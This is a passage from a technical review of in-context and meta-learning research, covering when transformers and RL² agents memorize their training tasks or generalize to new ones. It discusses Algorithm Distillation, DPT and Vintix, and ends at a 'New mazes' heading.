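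With few training tasks, the transformer was accurate from the first image and did not improve within a sequence. With more tasks, it improved within a sequence, but only on the scrambles from training, which looks like pure task inference. It improved on new scrambles only when trained on many tasks, and then it also improved on scrambled images of clothing from a different dataset, Fashion-MNIST.

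After training on digits and seeing 99 labelled examples of a new task, the transformer classified the next image correctly 74% of the time for digits and 62% for clothing. Gradient descent, applied to the same examples one by one, reached 70% and 51%. On small colour photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset), the transformer reached 19%, where guessing gives 10%. The learned procedure therefore carries over to other images, though all these tests kept the format of ten labels and a fixed input size.

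A recurrent LSTM network trained in the same way reached only 25% on digits and 28% on clothing. Kirsch and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the network's memory during a task. When they varied that size, architectures with equal memory performed about equally well despite having very different numbers of weights. RL² also uses a recurrent network, which has to compress all its experience into a hidden state. It might need a much larger hidden state to learn unfamiliar tasks, however many tasks it had trained on.

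Kirsch and colleagues found that larger networks were more likely to generalise, while Raventós and colleagues found that enlarging a small transformer raised the number of training tasks it needed. These results seem to conflict, but both can be true if a network must reach a certain size to carry out a learning procedure at all, and uses any capacity beyond that to store tasks.

Adding tasks also makes training harder. In one of Kirsch and colleagues' runs, the loss barely moved for about 35,000 steps before dropping sharply. These plateaus grew longer with more tasks and shorter with larger batches, so some configurations were still on a plateau when training stopped at 50,000 steps. Using one fixed label order for part of each batch removed the plateau. The network first memorized that easy part, then learned the general procedure.

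### Loss against complexity

The memorizing predictor almost always has the lower training loss, so it needs explaining why training ever produces the other one. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a trade-off between how well a strategy fits the training data and how complex it is. They trained transformers in three settings, in each of which the two predictors take a simple form:

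| Setting | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Draws of coloured balls from an urn | Works out which training urn this is and uses its proportions | Counts each colour and adds one to every count |
| Linear regression | Averages the training vectors, weighted by fit | Ridge regression |
| Labelling a noisy item | Recalls the label stored for that item in training | Finds the matching item earlier in the sequence and copies its label |

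The generalizing predictor for urns is the tally rule applied to more than two outcomes. In all three settings, the transformers' predictions were close to the memorizing predictor's with few training tasks and close to the generalizing predictor's with many.

Wurgaft and colleagues then treat training itself as a Bayesian choice between the two strategies. After $N$ training steps with $M$ tasks, the log-odds in favour of memorizing are

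$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K$

$\Delta L$ is the memorizing predictor's advantage in training loss. $\Delta K$ is its extra complexity, estimated by compressing each predictor's code and stored data and comparing the compressed sizes, each raised to a fitted power $\beta$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ describe how quickly training turns data into evidence. The network's output is a blend of the two predictors, and the weight on the memorizing predictor rises from 0 to 1 as $\eta$ increases.

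The memorizing predictor has to store every training task, so $\Delta K$ grows with the number of tasks $M$. Its advantage $\Delta L$ shrinks as $M$ grows, because a larger set of training tasks resembles the whole family more closely. A network trained on more tasks therefore keeps the simpler, generalizing strategy for longer.

This formula closely reproduces the transformers' predictions with only the three constants fitted for each set of 11 training runs. Across 72 such sets, the correlation-based scores averaged 0.97 for regression and for urns, and agreement averaged 0.92 for classification. But the comparison used sequences from the training tasks, so it doesn't directly test predictions on new tasks. Also, in three classification conditions the compression estimate failed to capture how easy it is to memorize a few items, so Wurgaft and colleagues corrected it by hand, multiplying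 the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five.

### Generalization that fades

Because $N$ multiplies only the loss term, more training eventually favours memorizing over generalizing if memorizing has the lower loss. Wurgaft and colleagues found that, at moderate values of $M$, transformers first did well on new tasks and then lost this ability with further training, a pattern called transient generalization. An early and a late checkpoint of the same network can therefore support opposite conclusions about whether it can learn new tasks.

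Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the time at which memorizing takes over:

$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$

For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.5, the exponent is 2, so doubling the complexity gap quadruples $N^*$. Halving the loss advantage as well makes $N^*$ 16 times its original value. In the urn experiments, $N^*$ grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks, as the formula predicts. If the two predictors become nearly identical, $N^*$ can exceed the length of any realistic training run.

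Raventós and colleagues had seen the same rise and fall below their threshold, but they reported that above it, longer training only brings the network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this. They use a relative distance,

$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d_{\text{gen}} - d_{\text{mem}}}{d_{\text{between}}}\right)$

which is 0 if the network matches the generalizing predictor and 1 if it matches the memorizing one. Suppose the predictors are 0.35 apart, and that training moves the network from 0.10 to 0.09 away from the generalizing predictor and from 0.30 to 0.26 away from the memorizing one. It is now closer to both, yet $d_{\text{rel}}$ has risen from 0.21 to 0.26. Wurgaft and colleagues observed this pattern in regression with 256 and 512 tasks, which was enough for their networks to keep generalizing throughout 100,000 steps.

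Wurgaft and colleagues' result shows that measuring only a network's distance to ridge regression can miss a drift towards memorization. It doesn't show that networks trained on 32,768 tasks, as in the earlier study, would ever stop solving new ones. By their formula, that could take more training than anyone would do.

### Whether the generalizing regime is Bayesian

Wurgaft and colleagues also object to the label "non-Bayesian". Ridge regression is the Bayes-optimal predictor for the distribution the training tasks came from, so a network that matches it behaves like a Bayesian with a broader prior. They add a second prior, over strategies, that gives simpler ones more weight. Under that prior, a Bayesian with limited training can correctly choose the generalizing predictor even though the memorizing predictor fits the data better.

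This resolves the argument over the label "non-Bayesian", because Raventós and colleagues meant it with respect to the training set, and Wurgaft and colleagues agree that the generalizing predictor isn't optimal for that set. The relabelling doesn't explain where the broader prior comes from. The training set held a finite list of vectors, and the loss favoured a predictor that covers only those vectors. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute the extra breadth to a bias towards simple solutions, which is a property of networks and their training. Their account uses three constants to predict when the broad prior will take over. This makes it more informative than choosing a prior afterwards, which could make almost any behaviour fit a Bayesian description.

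In the dispute about trained agents, these results rule out the narrowest task-inference account, in which a network can only recognise its training tasks. They don't show that a network can learn tasks from other families. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024) describes transformers trained on up to a million linear regression tasks, far above the threshold Raventós and colleagues found. None could do regression on quadratic functions or on the outputs of small neural networks, and adding more linear tasks did not help.

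### Separate circuits for recognising and learning

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found different circuits for the two predictors inside the same small network. This is evidence that recognising a task and learning it are different computations, not two descriptions of one. They trained two-layer transformers on a fixed set of Markov chains, which are random sequences where the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities.

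In the generalizing phase, the network looks back for earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came next. This circuit, known as an induction head, needs no stored knowledge of any particular chain. In the memorizing phase, the network instead averages information about all neighbouring pairs of states into a single vector, which Gibson and colleagues call a task vector. Later layers use this vector to retrieve a stored transition table. When they inserted the task vector from a chain B sequence while the network was reading a chain A sequence, the network predicted according to chain B's table. Further tests suggested that the vector encodes the posterior over training chains rather than the chain's statistics.

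They found two thresholds, which helps reconcile the earlier studies. Below the lower one, at about 94 chains, the network memorizes without ever learning the full generalizing solution. Above it, the induction head forms before memorization gets far. Near the boundary, the outcome depends on the random starting weights, and at exactly 94 chains some runs developed an induction head while others never did. Slowing the formation of the induction head roughly doubled this threshold. Giving the network the identity of the current chain, which speeds up memorization, raised it about tenfold. The lower threshold therefore seems to depend on whether the induction head or the memorizing circuit develops faster.

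The upper threshold is at about 7,000 chains and seems to depend on storage capacity. Between the two thresholds, generalization is temporary and lasts longer with more chains. Gibson and colleagues estimated the upper threshold by extrapolating to the number of chains at which that duration becomes infinite. A different extrapolation, from the share of chains the network memorizes, gave about 5,000. They did not observe permanent generalization directly, and no finite training run could show it.

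The match between circuit and account does not always hold, because the memorising circuit can also learn to generalise. It did so in a simplified model when there were enough training chains and the task vector had at least about 100 dimensions, enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities. Finding a compact task representation inside an agent is therefore not enough to show that it only recognises training tasks.

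### Which tasks, as well as how many

The number of training tasks doesn't measure how different they are. A thousand bandits with payoff rates near 0.5 are less varied than a hundred with rates spread from 0 to 1. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) therefore varies the region of task space that training covers. Each task is a linear regression defined by a vector on a sphere, and the training vectors come from a cap around one pole. The transformers learned to solve tasks near the opposite pole only when the cap extended about 120° from its centre, and this angle barely changed with the dimension.

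The share of the sphere that such a cap covers depends on the dimension. I estimate from the geometry that a 120° cap leaves out a quarter of the surface in three dimensions and about 6% in ten.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, prove a related result for a much simpler network with one layer of linear attention. Its prediction for a new input $x$ has the form

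$\hat{y} = x^\top A\, c, \qquad c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$

where $A$ comes from the trained weights. With random inputs and many examples, $c$ approaches the task vector $w$ itself, so the network would be right on every task if $A$ left all vectors unchanged. Training achieves this only for directions in which the training tasks vary, and leaves $A$ close to zero in the others.

If every training task in a three-dimensional space lies along the first or second axis, the trained network also solves the task $(1, 1, 0)$. This task never appears in training, but it is a sum of directions that training covered. On the task $(0, 0, 1)$, the network predicts roughly zero however many examples it sees. Kwon and colleagues conclude that test tasks must lie within the span of the training tasks, which is the set of all their weighted sums. They also show that diversity can speed up training.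 If two groups of tasks share some directions but not all, the slow early phase is up to about 17% shorter.

Training tasks that span the whole space aren't sufficient for a full transformer to generalise. Even a tiny cap on a sphere spans the space, but the transformers trained on caps needed 120°. A full transformer can fit a specialised rule to the region it has seen, which the linear network in the proof can't do.

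### Evidence from reinforcement learning

These thresholds all come from supervised prediction, where the network's outputs don't affect which examples it sees. There is much less evidence from reinforcement learning. According to *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (2022), most studies of meta-reinforcement learning assume an unlimited supply of training tasks, in effect drawing new ones at every iteration, so they can't reveal a threshold.

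An exception is *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning* (2023), which varies the number of training tasks in MiniHack, a set of small dungeon games. Average scores on five unseen games rose as the number of training games went from one to eight, then levelled off. Scores rose whether or not the context included an example of the new game, so part of the gain came from knowledge stored in the weights. It is unclear from this study how diversity affects learning from the context. Eight games also can't be compared directly with 8,192 scrambles, since a whole game contains far more variety than one reshuffling of labels.

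| Study | What the network predicts | Training tasks at the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Kirsch and colleagues | Image labels | At least 8,192 |
| Raventós and colleagues, larger transformer | Regression outputs, 8 dimensions | 16,384 to 32,768 |
| Raventós and colleagues, smaller transformer | Regression outputs, 8 dimensions | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| Gibson and colleagues | Next state of a Markov chain | About 94 (temporary), about 7,000 (lasting) |
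| MiniHack study | Actions in a game | Levels off at about 8, with no clear threshold |

Small bandits are poorly suited to finding a threshold, because the two predictors agree after few training tasks. After 50 pulls of each arm, the agent knows each payoff rate to within about 0.07. If the training rates are spread evenly, about 20 of a thousand two-armed bandits fall within that margin on both arms, and averaging over those 20 gives nearly the right answer. Chen and colleagues used 80,000 training tasks for their five-armed bandits. With that many tasks and 20 pulls of each arm, the same calculation gives about 45 bandits within the margin. For regression in 8 dimensions with 32,768 tasks, it gives far less than one, which is why regression can separate the predictors.

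### Theory for a finite set of tasks

*Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* uses density estimation. The training tasks are a sample from an unknown distribution, and the learner estimates that distribution, then finds a policy suited to the estimate. Let $p$ be the true distribution over tasks and $q$ the estimate, and suppose the total reward in any task lies between 0 and $T$. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between $p$ and $q$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of tasks. Any fixed policy's average reward under $p$ then differs from its average reward under $q$ by at most $T\delta$. On tasks drawn from $p$, the best policy for $q$ therefore earns on average at most $2T\delta$ less than the best policy for $p$, because the estimate can misjudge each of the two policies by up to $T\delta$. For example, in a bandit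 task with 100 pulls and a reward between 0 and 1 for each pull, an estimate with $\delta = 0.02$ reduces the average total reward by at most 4.

This bound is uninformative for the memorizing prior, because a list of separate points and a continuous distribution have $\delta = 1$, however long the list. Smoothing the points into a continuous estimate brings $\delta$ below 1. Adding tasks lowers it further, but slowly when a task has many parameters. For a smooth distribution over $k$ parameters, the standard estimation error shrinks like $n^{-2/(k+4)}$ with $n$ tasks. Halving it takes 8 times as many tasks when $k$ is 2, and 4,096 times as many when $k$ is 20.

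This is why *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* combines density estimation with dimensionality reduction, a search for a few hidden numbers that determine all the others. This would help with the ten-armed bandits of Lee and colleagues, whose payoffs all depended on two hidden numbers. The transformers in the regression experiments did much better than these rates suggest, as their threshold only doubled each time the dimension doubled. The rates allow for any smooth distribution, whereas those tasks came from a plain normal distribution that a simple rule handles well.

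### What changes when the agent must explore

In regression, a network with the wrong prior still receives informative examples of the new task, whereas an agent with the wrong prior may never collect them. Suppose exactly one of ten levers gives a reward, and in all the training tasks it was one of the first five. If the rewarded lever in a new task is lever 7, an agent with the memorizing prior tries the first five levers, and its prior then gives no guidance on which to try next. A predictor given a record of lever 7 giving a reward could copy that fact, but the agent has to produce that record itself by trying the lever.

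Avoiding such gaps by training on every case can take many tasks. If each training task places the reward at random in one of ten positions, it takes 44 tasks to reduce the chance that a particular position never appeared to 1%. With 1,000 positions, it takes about 4,600. An agent that had learned the rule "search every position" would need far fewer, so if it started searching untried positions that early, this would be good evidence of general learning.

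Task length should also matter. A win-or-lose pull gives at most one bit of information, so identifying one of 32,768 equally likely bandits takes at least 15 pulls on average. An agent with only 20 pulls therefore gains little from memorizing them all. If Wurgaft and colleagues' trade-off also holds for reward-trained agents, this small advantage should delay memorization, and agents should need fewer training tasks for lasting generalization when tasks are short.

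In reinforcement learning, the agent's behaviour also affects its training data, whereas the supervised experiments keep the mixture of sequences fixed. An agent that learns to recognise its training tasks after a few pulls stops producing the long, exploratory histories from which it might have learned a general procedure. This could make early memorization harder to escape than in supervised prediction, which would raise the number of training tasks needed. The supervised thresholds are therefore only a rough guide for RL² agents.

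## Do transformers trained on recorded experience learn an algorithm or recognise the task?

Transformers trained on recorded experience can reach goals that no training task used, so they do more than look up stored tasks. But in most of the published experiments, the tasks differ only in where the reward is, and an agent could solve them by finding that place once and returning to it. The best evidence for a more general algorithm is a bandit test of Algorithm Distillation (AD), although its test tasks did appear in training, if rarely.

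### Algorithm Distillation on navigation games

Laskin and colleagues tested AD on a bandit and four navigation games. They chose games where the agent can't see which task it faces and must explore, and where several episodes fit into the transformer's context. In the three "dark" games, the agent sees only its own coordinates on a grid and looks for invisible cells. In Watermaze, based on a classic test of spatial memory in animals, it sees a 3D room from a first-person view and looks for a hidden platform, using coloured wall patterns as landmarks.

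| Game | What differs between tasks | AD's final reward compared with RL² | What is enough once the agent has found the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room, 9 × 9 | Goal cell (81 possibilities) | Equal | Remembering one cell |
| Dark Room (Hard), 17 × 17, with one reward per episode | Goal cell (289) | Equal | Remembering one cell |
| Dark Key-to-Door, 9 × 9 | Key cell and door cell (6,561 pairs) | Equal | Remembering two cells and their order |
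| Watermaze | Platform position (continuous) | Within 13% | Remembering one position and recognising it from images |

In the dark games, the recordings came from A3C, a standard algorithm that ran 100 copies of the agent in parallel on each task and pooled what they learned. In Watermaze, they came from a version of DQN, another standard algorithm, running 16 copies. The trained transformer improved from episode to episode in all four games with its weights frozen. The approximate upper bound was the performance of RL², which could interact with the games during training, after a billion training steps.

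The same transformer did much worse when trained only on recordings of expert play, a baseline Laskin and colleagues call expert distillation. Its reward stayed flat or fell in three games, and in Key-to-Door it improved slightly because the random starting position sometimes put the agent next to the key. An expert walks straight to the goal in every episode, so its recordings contain no searching and no failed episodes. Repeating the last episode was therefore always right in training. A transformer trained on these recordings could walk to some cell, receive no reward, and walk there again in the next episode.

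Laskin and colleagues also varied the number of Key-to-Door training tasks, which adds a reinforcement learning measurement to the thresholds in the previous section. With 1, 9 or 18 tasks, the transformer didn't improve at all on test tasks. With 37, 75 or 151 it improved a little, and the best results came from 1,212 and 2,424. Each task is a pair of cells, one for the key and one for the door. If the pairs are random, about 15% of cells have never held the key after 151 tasks. After 1,212 tasks, practically every cell has held it, 15 times on average, so the unseen test tasks are new pairings of cells that already appeared in training.

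### Going back to where the reward was

A simple rule could explain the results in all these games. If the context contains a reward, the agent goes to where it appeared, and otherwise it wanders. In Dark Room the goal never moves and every step has a predictable effect, so one rewarded step reveals everything that distinguishes this task from the others. From then on, an agent following the rule earns the maximum reward without needing to estimate the value of actions or weigh exploration against exploitation. To match the recordings, the transformer would also have to judge from the context how skilled the source agent was at that point, and act with about the same skill.

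The experiments on context length fit this explanation. AD began to improve across episodes once its context was about one episode long, and two to four episodes were enough for near-optimal play. That is enough context to remember a successful episode but very little for learning a complicated environment. For example, a 9 × 9 grid with five actions has 405 combinations of cell and action. Four episodes of 20 steps give only 80 steps, so the context can't hold even one trial of each combination, let alone enough trials to estimate how often an unreliable action works.

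In another experiment, Laskin and colleagues filled the context with recordings of partly trained agents, from nearly random to nearly expert. Expert distillation kept playing at the level of the recording, whereas AD improved until it was near-optimal, and did so faster when the recording was better. This shows that AD doesn't just copy the policy in its context. But a better recording also reaches the goal more often, so the simple rule predicts the same pattern.

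Watermaze and Key-to-Door are harder than Dark Room. In Watermaze, the agent has to recognise a place from images and steer towards it. In Key-to-Door, the agent starts each episode in a random cell, so it has to know how to reach a given cell from anywhere rather than replay earlier moves. But both skills are the same in every task, so training can store them in the weights, and the agent only needs to get one or two positions from the context.

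Returning to whatever was rewarded is an elementary form of learning, and an agent that does this for any cell on the grid has learned a rule that works across the whole family of tasks. The games are also too simple to show that the transformer learned only this rule, because a full reinforcement learning algorithm would behave much the same way on them. It is also not very surprising that a sequence model trained on thousands of examples of a learner's improvement can reproduce it. It would be much better evidence of a general algorithm if a transformer trained only on Dark Room then learned, within its context, to collect keys and unlock boxes.

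### The bandit whose good arms were rare in training

The bandit test comes closer to separating the two accounts. It has ten arms and 100 pulls, and the recordings came from UCB, the algorithm that pulls the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. The reward was under an odd-numbered arm 95% of the time in training and under an even-numbered arm 95% of the time in testing. AD and RL² learned well on tasks from the training distribution. On the reversed tasks, AD did nearly as well as UCB, while RL² and expert distillation failed.

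AD's success is what one would expect if the transformer had copied UCB. UCB tries every arm, odd or even, so recordings of odd-arm tasks also show how it explores the even arms. RL², by contrast, learns from its own reward, which gives it an incentive to neglect arms that rarely give reward.

The reversed tasks were still within the training distribution, since the reward was under an even arm 5% of the time in training. An exact Bayesian agent with the training prior would therefore cope with them. In a simplified version where one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, it would try the five odd arms first and then the even ones. It would make 6.75 unrewarded pulls on average in the reversed test and collect about 93 out of 100, compared with 95.5 for an agent that tries the arms in random order. With noisy rewards the gap would be larger, but exact task inference would still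 not fail the way RL² did. RL²'s failure looks more like poor training on rare histories, which contribute little to its objective. The test therefore shows that AD can learn a rule that doesn't depend on the training prior, but it is weaker evidence about whether AD could handle a bandit that training had left out altogether.

### Why AD learns faster than its source

AD reached good performance in far fewer steps than the algorithms that produced its recordings, although those algorithms ended up slightly better. Laskin and colleagues attribute the reduction in steps to A3C's parallel copies. The dataset stored each copy's history separately, so a transformer that reproduced one of the 100 histories would need only a hundredth of the steps A3C used in total.

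They found a similar gain without parallel copies. They ran a single-copy A3C on 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes each and kept every tenth episode, so each history showed the same improvement in 200 episodes. The transformer trained on these shortened histories learned much faster on test tasks than A3C did. This comparison counts only the steps taken at test time. The transformer starts each test with everything it learned from the recordings, which took up to 205 million steps to make (at most 50 per episode), whereas A3C starts from scratch.

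The gain also affects what AD converges to. In theory, AD's target is the source algorithm itself, with no prior over tasks. That holds only if the transformer sees everything that influenced the source's choices. With a short context, skipped episodes or 99 other copies, part of that experience is missing. Call the visible context $c$ and the missing experience $u$. The prediction with the lowest log loss is then

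$P(a \mid c) = \sum_m P(m \mid c)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{source}}(a \mid c, u) \mid m, c\right]$

where $m$ is the task. If nothing is missing, the source's choice is the same function of $c$ in every task, and the posterior $P(m \mid c)$ drops out. Otherwise the posterior stays, and the best prediction depends on which tasks were common in training. A bandit record of 100 pulls is short enough for a transformer to read in full, so the target there can be UCB. In the navigation games, the A3C agent's skill came from experience that the transformer never saw, so even a perfectly trained AD model would have to fill the gap by inferring the task. The speed-up in these games is therefore weak evidence that AD found a better learning algorithm.

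### Held-out goals and DPT

Lee and colleagues tested the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) on a 10 × 10 Dark Room with episodes of 100 steps. They used 80 cells as training goals and held out the other 20. DPT did about as well on the held-out goals as on the training goals. When its context was a recording of expert play, it was near-optimal. When its context was random play with an average return of 1.1, DPT achieved a return of 61.5.

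A predictor that had memorized the 80 training goals would assign zero probability to a reward in a held-out cell, so this result rules out a plain lookup of training tasks. Generalizing from the 80 training goals to the 20 held-out goals is a small step, however. A held-out cell away from the walls has a better than 99% chance of being next to a training goal. The labelled action was always to move vertically until level with the goal and then horizontally, so an agent could produce it just by comparing its coordinates with those of the rewarded cell.

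Lee and colleagues observed that DPT walked straight to the goal whenever the recording contained a step onto it. By a rough calculation, this behaviour could account for most of DPT's score of 61.5. If each of the 100 recorded steps landed on a random one of the 100 cells, the goal would appear in $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, of the recordings. Walking straight to a known goal from the starting corner scores about 92 on average, so DPT would average about 58 even if it scored nothing with the other recordings. If the recorded steps clustered in parts of the room, fewer recordings would contain the goal and this behaviour would account for less of the score.

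Starting with an empty context, DPT solved the held-out tasks faster than AD and reached a higher final reward than RL², which had four episodes to adapt. PPO, a standard algorithm that learned each task from scratch, made no significant progress in 40 episodes. DPT must therefore search the room effectively, but effective search helps any agent that has learned to expect one fixed goal on a grid.

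Lee and colleagues ran several other tests, which differ in how much they require of the agent.

| Test of DPT | What is new at test time | What would be enough to solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room with held-out goals | The goal cell | Going to the rewarded cell |
| Dark Room with shuffled actions | Which action moves the agent which way | Noting what each action does |
| Miniworld, a 3D room with four coloured boxes | Nothing, since all four tasks appear in training | Remembering which colour paid |
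| Bandits with unfamiliar reward noise | The spread of the rewards | Averaging each arm's rewards |
| Bandits with hidden structure | Two hidden numbers, drawn as in training | Inferring the two numbers |

The test with shuffled actions is the one where remembering the goal would not help, because the goal was always in the same corner. DPT inferred the right policy for all 20 held-out permutations from 100 recorded steps. Five actions have 120 permutations, and each pairing of an action with an effect occurs in 24 of them. If training used the other 100, every pairing appeared in at least four of those, so DPT combined familiar pairings in a new way, as AD did with keys and doors.

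### Bandits with unfamiliar noise and hidden structure

Lee and colleagues trained DPT on five-armed bandits whose rewards had a standard deviation of 0.3, then changed the noise or switched to rewards of 0 or 1. DPT kept performing well, but this is weak evidence of general learning because averaging each arm's results also works for the new rewards. A Bayesian agent that wrongly assumed a standard deviation of 0.3 would treat a 0-or-1 reward as up to 2.8 times as informative as it is, since such rewards have a variance of up to 0.25 instead of 0.09. It would be overconfident but would usually still find the best arm.

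On the ten-armed bandits with two hidden numbers, DPT's efficient exploration relied on structure that all the tasks share. Each arm has two fixed features, and its average reward is the first feature times the task's first hidden number plus the second feature times the second hidden number. For example, if three arms have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the first two have average rewards of 0.4 and −0.1, the third must have an average reward of 0.3. An agent that knows the features can work this out without pulling the third arm.

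DPT never received the features as input, so it must have learned their effect during training. Lee and colleagues used the same features in training and testing and drew the test tasks from the training distribution. What DPT learned about this family of tasks could make its predictions wrong on another. If the third arm's features were (1, −1) in a new family, its mean reward would be 0.5, but a DPT relying on the old features would still predict 0.3. The experiment is strong evidence for sophisticated task inference, in line with the theory that DPT approximates posterior sampling (though trained models depart from it in detail). It gives little support to the general-learning account.

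### What the recordings must contain

If AD works by copying a learning algorithm, it should need recordings of one. In *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2024) instead recorded an agent that already knew the goal. They gradually lowered its probability $\varepsilon$ of acting at random from 1 to 0, so its behaviour changed from random to expert although it learned nothing. A transformer trained on such recordings solved unseen tasks in Dark Room (65 training goals and 16 test goals), Key-to-Door and Watermaze.

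No learning algorithm produced these recordings, so the transformer can't have copied one. It could have learned to work out where the demonstrator was heading and to act with less and less noise. The goal can be inferred from the demonstrator's moves before any reward arrives, because with five actions and $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the demonstrator makes the intended move 60% of the time and each other move 10% of the time. At test time the agent's own moves carry no such information, so it has to rely on rewards. These results show that improvement within a context doesn't require training data from a learning algorithm, but they don't prove that AD trained on real learning histories works the same way.

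Zisman and colleagues also kept the noise from falling to zero, so even the best play in the recordings was poor. The agents still outperformed it.

| Game | Best recorded policy | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Key-to-Door | 1.0 | 1.74 |
| Watermaze | 0.52 | 0.92 |

Part of this gain may come from filtering out the demonstrator's random moves. If $\varepsilon$ ends at 0.6, the demonstrator still makes the intended move 52% of the time and each other move 12% of the time. An agent that always chose the most probable move would play perfectly once it knew the goal, even if it had not learned how to improve a policy.

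When Zisman and colleagues lowered the demonstrator's average reward in Key-to-Door to 0.3, out of a maximum of 2, the trained agent learned to fetch the key but not to find the door, probably because the recordings hardly ever showed the door opening. A general reinforcement learner would have kept exploring after finding the key and eventually discovered that opening the door also gives reward. With the amount of data fixed, lowering the demonstrator's noise over 2,000 episodes per task gave the best results, while 200 and 10,000 episodes both gave smaller gains. If the demonstrator improves very slowly, the improvement may be too small to detect within the transformer's short context.

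Recordings don't even need to be in order of improvement. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, trained a transformer on recordings of mediocre play and gave more weight to the better actions. Each recorded action counts in the loss with weight

$w = e^{A/\eta}$

where $A$ is the action's advantage, meaning how much more future reward it brings than the recorded policy's average action in that state. With $\eta = 1$, the value they used, an action with an advantage of 1 gets a weight of 2.7 and one with an advantage of −1 gets 0.37. Nobody knows the true advantages, so two further transformers estimate them from the recordings.

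For Dark Room, Dong and colleagues mixed optimal and random moves so that the average reward in the recordings was less than 30% of the optimal reward. They used Lee and colleagues' split of 80 training and 20 test goals. Their agent started below AD and DPT but overtook both within 40 episodes, while the same transformer without the weights did poorly. It also beat AD on two robot-control problems where, as in Dark Room, the tasks differ only in a target, such as a position for a robot hand to reach or a running speed between 0 and 3. With 35 training speeds, the average gap between neighbours is about 0.09, so an unseen speed is usually close to a training speed.

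Dong and colleagues say their method needs recordings with reasonable rewards, and that random play alone is very unlikely to reveal near-optimal actions without some information about good policies. DPT can learn from random play because its labels supply that information. Lee and colleagues also replaced the perfect labels with actions from PPO agents trained on each task, and took the contexts from those agents' recordings. DPT did about as well as before and still outperformed AD on the same data.

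## How do meta-trained agents perform on tasks unlike their training tasks?

Meta-trained agents usually cope with small changes to a familiar task, such as 10% stronger gravity. Agents trained on enough varied tasks also do well on new goals and layouts in the same kind of world, but often by reusing a stored skill rather than learning in the new task. Results on wholly new environments are mixed. A transformer trained on 87 control tasks mostly failed on new ones. A language model trained on five games more than doubled its success rate on two others, although its earlier training on text may have helped.

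### How far a task is from training

Published tests fall roughly into three groups, based on how much the test tasks differ from the training tasks. The examples here are for an agent that has learned to find a goal in a maze.

| Distance | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New parameters | A number within a known family of tasks | The floor is more slippery |
| New goals or rules, same interface | What the agent must do, with the same sensors and actions | The agent must carry a key to a door |
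| New environment | Sensors, actions and dynamics | The agent must balance a pole on a cart |

A designer may think a task is similar to the training tasks when it is far from the agent's prior, or the reverse. For example, an agent trained on two bandits with swapped payoff rates may choose arms by tracking the odds of which bandit it faces. A bandit with payoff rates of 0.6 and 0.8 looks much like those two, but the agent can settle on its worse arm. Conversely, a game with a new name and new pictures may have a structure that the agent has met many times.

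A zero-shot policy can score well on a task however far it is from the training tasks, so better evidence of learning is a score that rises with experience of the task. Suppose one of ten buttons opens a door, and each episode allows 20 presses. An agent that has no memory and presses at random opens the door in $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%, of episodes, and it needs ten presses on average however long it plays. An agent that remembers needs 5.5 presses on average in the first episode and one press in every later episode. The number of presses per episode shows this difference more clearly than the success rates, which are 88% and 100%.

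### Changed gravity and set points

The most careful test of changed task parameters is *Vintix* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 300-million-parameter transformer on about 223 million recorded steps from four simulators. The 87 training tasks were 45 for a robot arm, 15 for a pair of robot hands, 11 for simulated bodies such as walkers, and 16 versions of an industrial control problem.

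Like Zisman and colleagues, they recorded a skilled demonstrator with fading noise in place of a learning algorithm. Since the actions here are continuous, such as the force of a motor, they blended the demonstrator's action with a random one:

$a = (1 - \varepsilon)\,a_{\text{demonstrator}} + \varepsilon\,u$

where $u$ is a random action and $\varepsilon$ falls from 1 to 0. If the demonstrator would push with force 0.8, the random action is −0.4 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the recorded push is 0.2. The transformer, called Vintix, learned to predict the next action in these recordings. It has a separate input layer for each group of tasks with the same sensors and actions, so it knows the group but has to infer the task within it. Polubarov and colleagues also rescaled the observations and rewards to make it harder to tell tasks apart from the raw numbers.

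On the training tasks, Vintix started with an empty context and performed poorly, then improved over many episodes to nearly the demonstrators' level. Polubarov and colleagues then tested it on changed versions of the tasks. For the simulated bodies, they raised or lowered gravity by 10% or added air resistance, which had been zero in training. For the industrial problem, they used set points (target values given to the controller) from 80 to 100, whereas training had covered 0 to 75. Vintix still came close to the demonstrators on both, though it needed more episodes with the simulated bodies and levelled off slightly lower on the industrial problem.

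Performance therefore rises with experience on tasks that training didn't include. The set points are the better evidence because they lie outside the training range, so an exact posterior over the training tasks gives them zero probability. But a controller tuned for a set point of 75 may also do quite well at 80, so the agent might only need to recognise the nearest training task. Similarly, a walking policy trained under the original gravity may still work when gravity is slightly heavier, because a policy that reacts to the body's current position and speed corrects many small errors, whatever their cause. Running the demonstrator for the original gravity, unchanged, under the new gravity would test this. If it earned nearly full reward, the agent's success under the new gravity would be little evidence of learning.

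### New mazes

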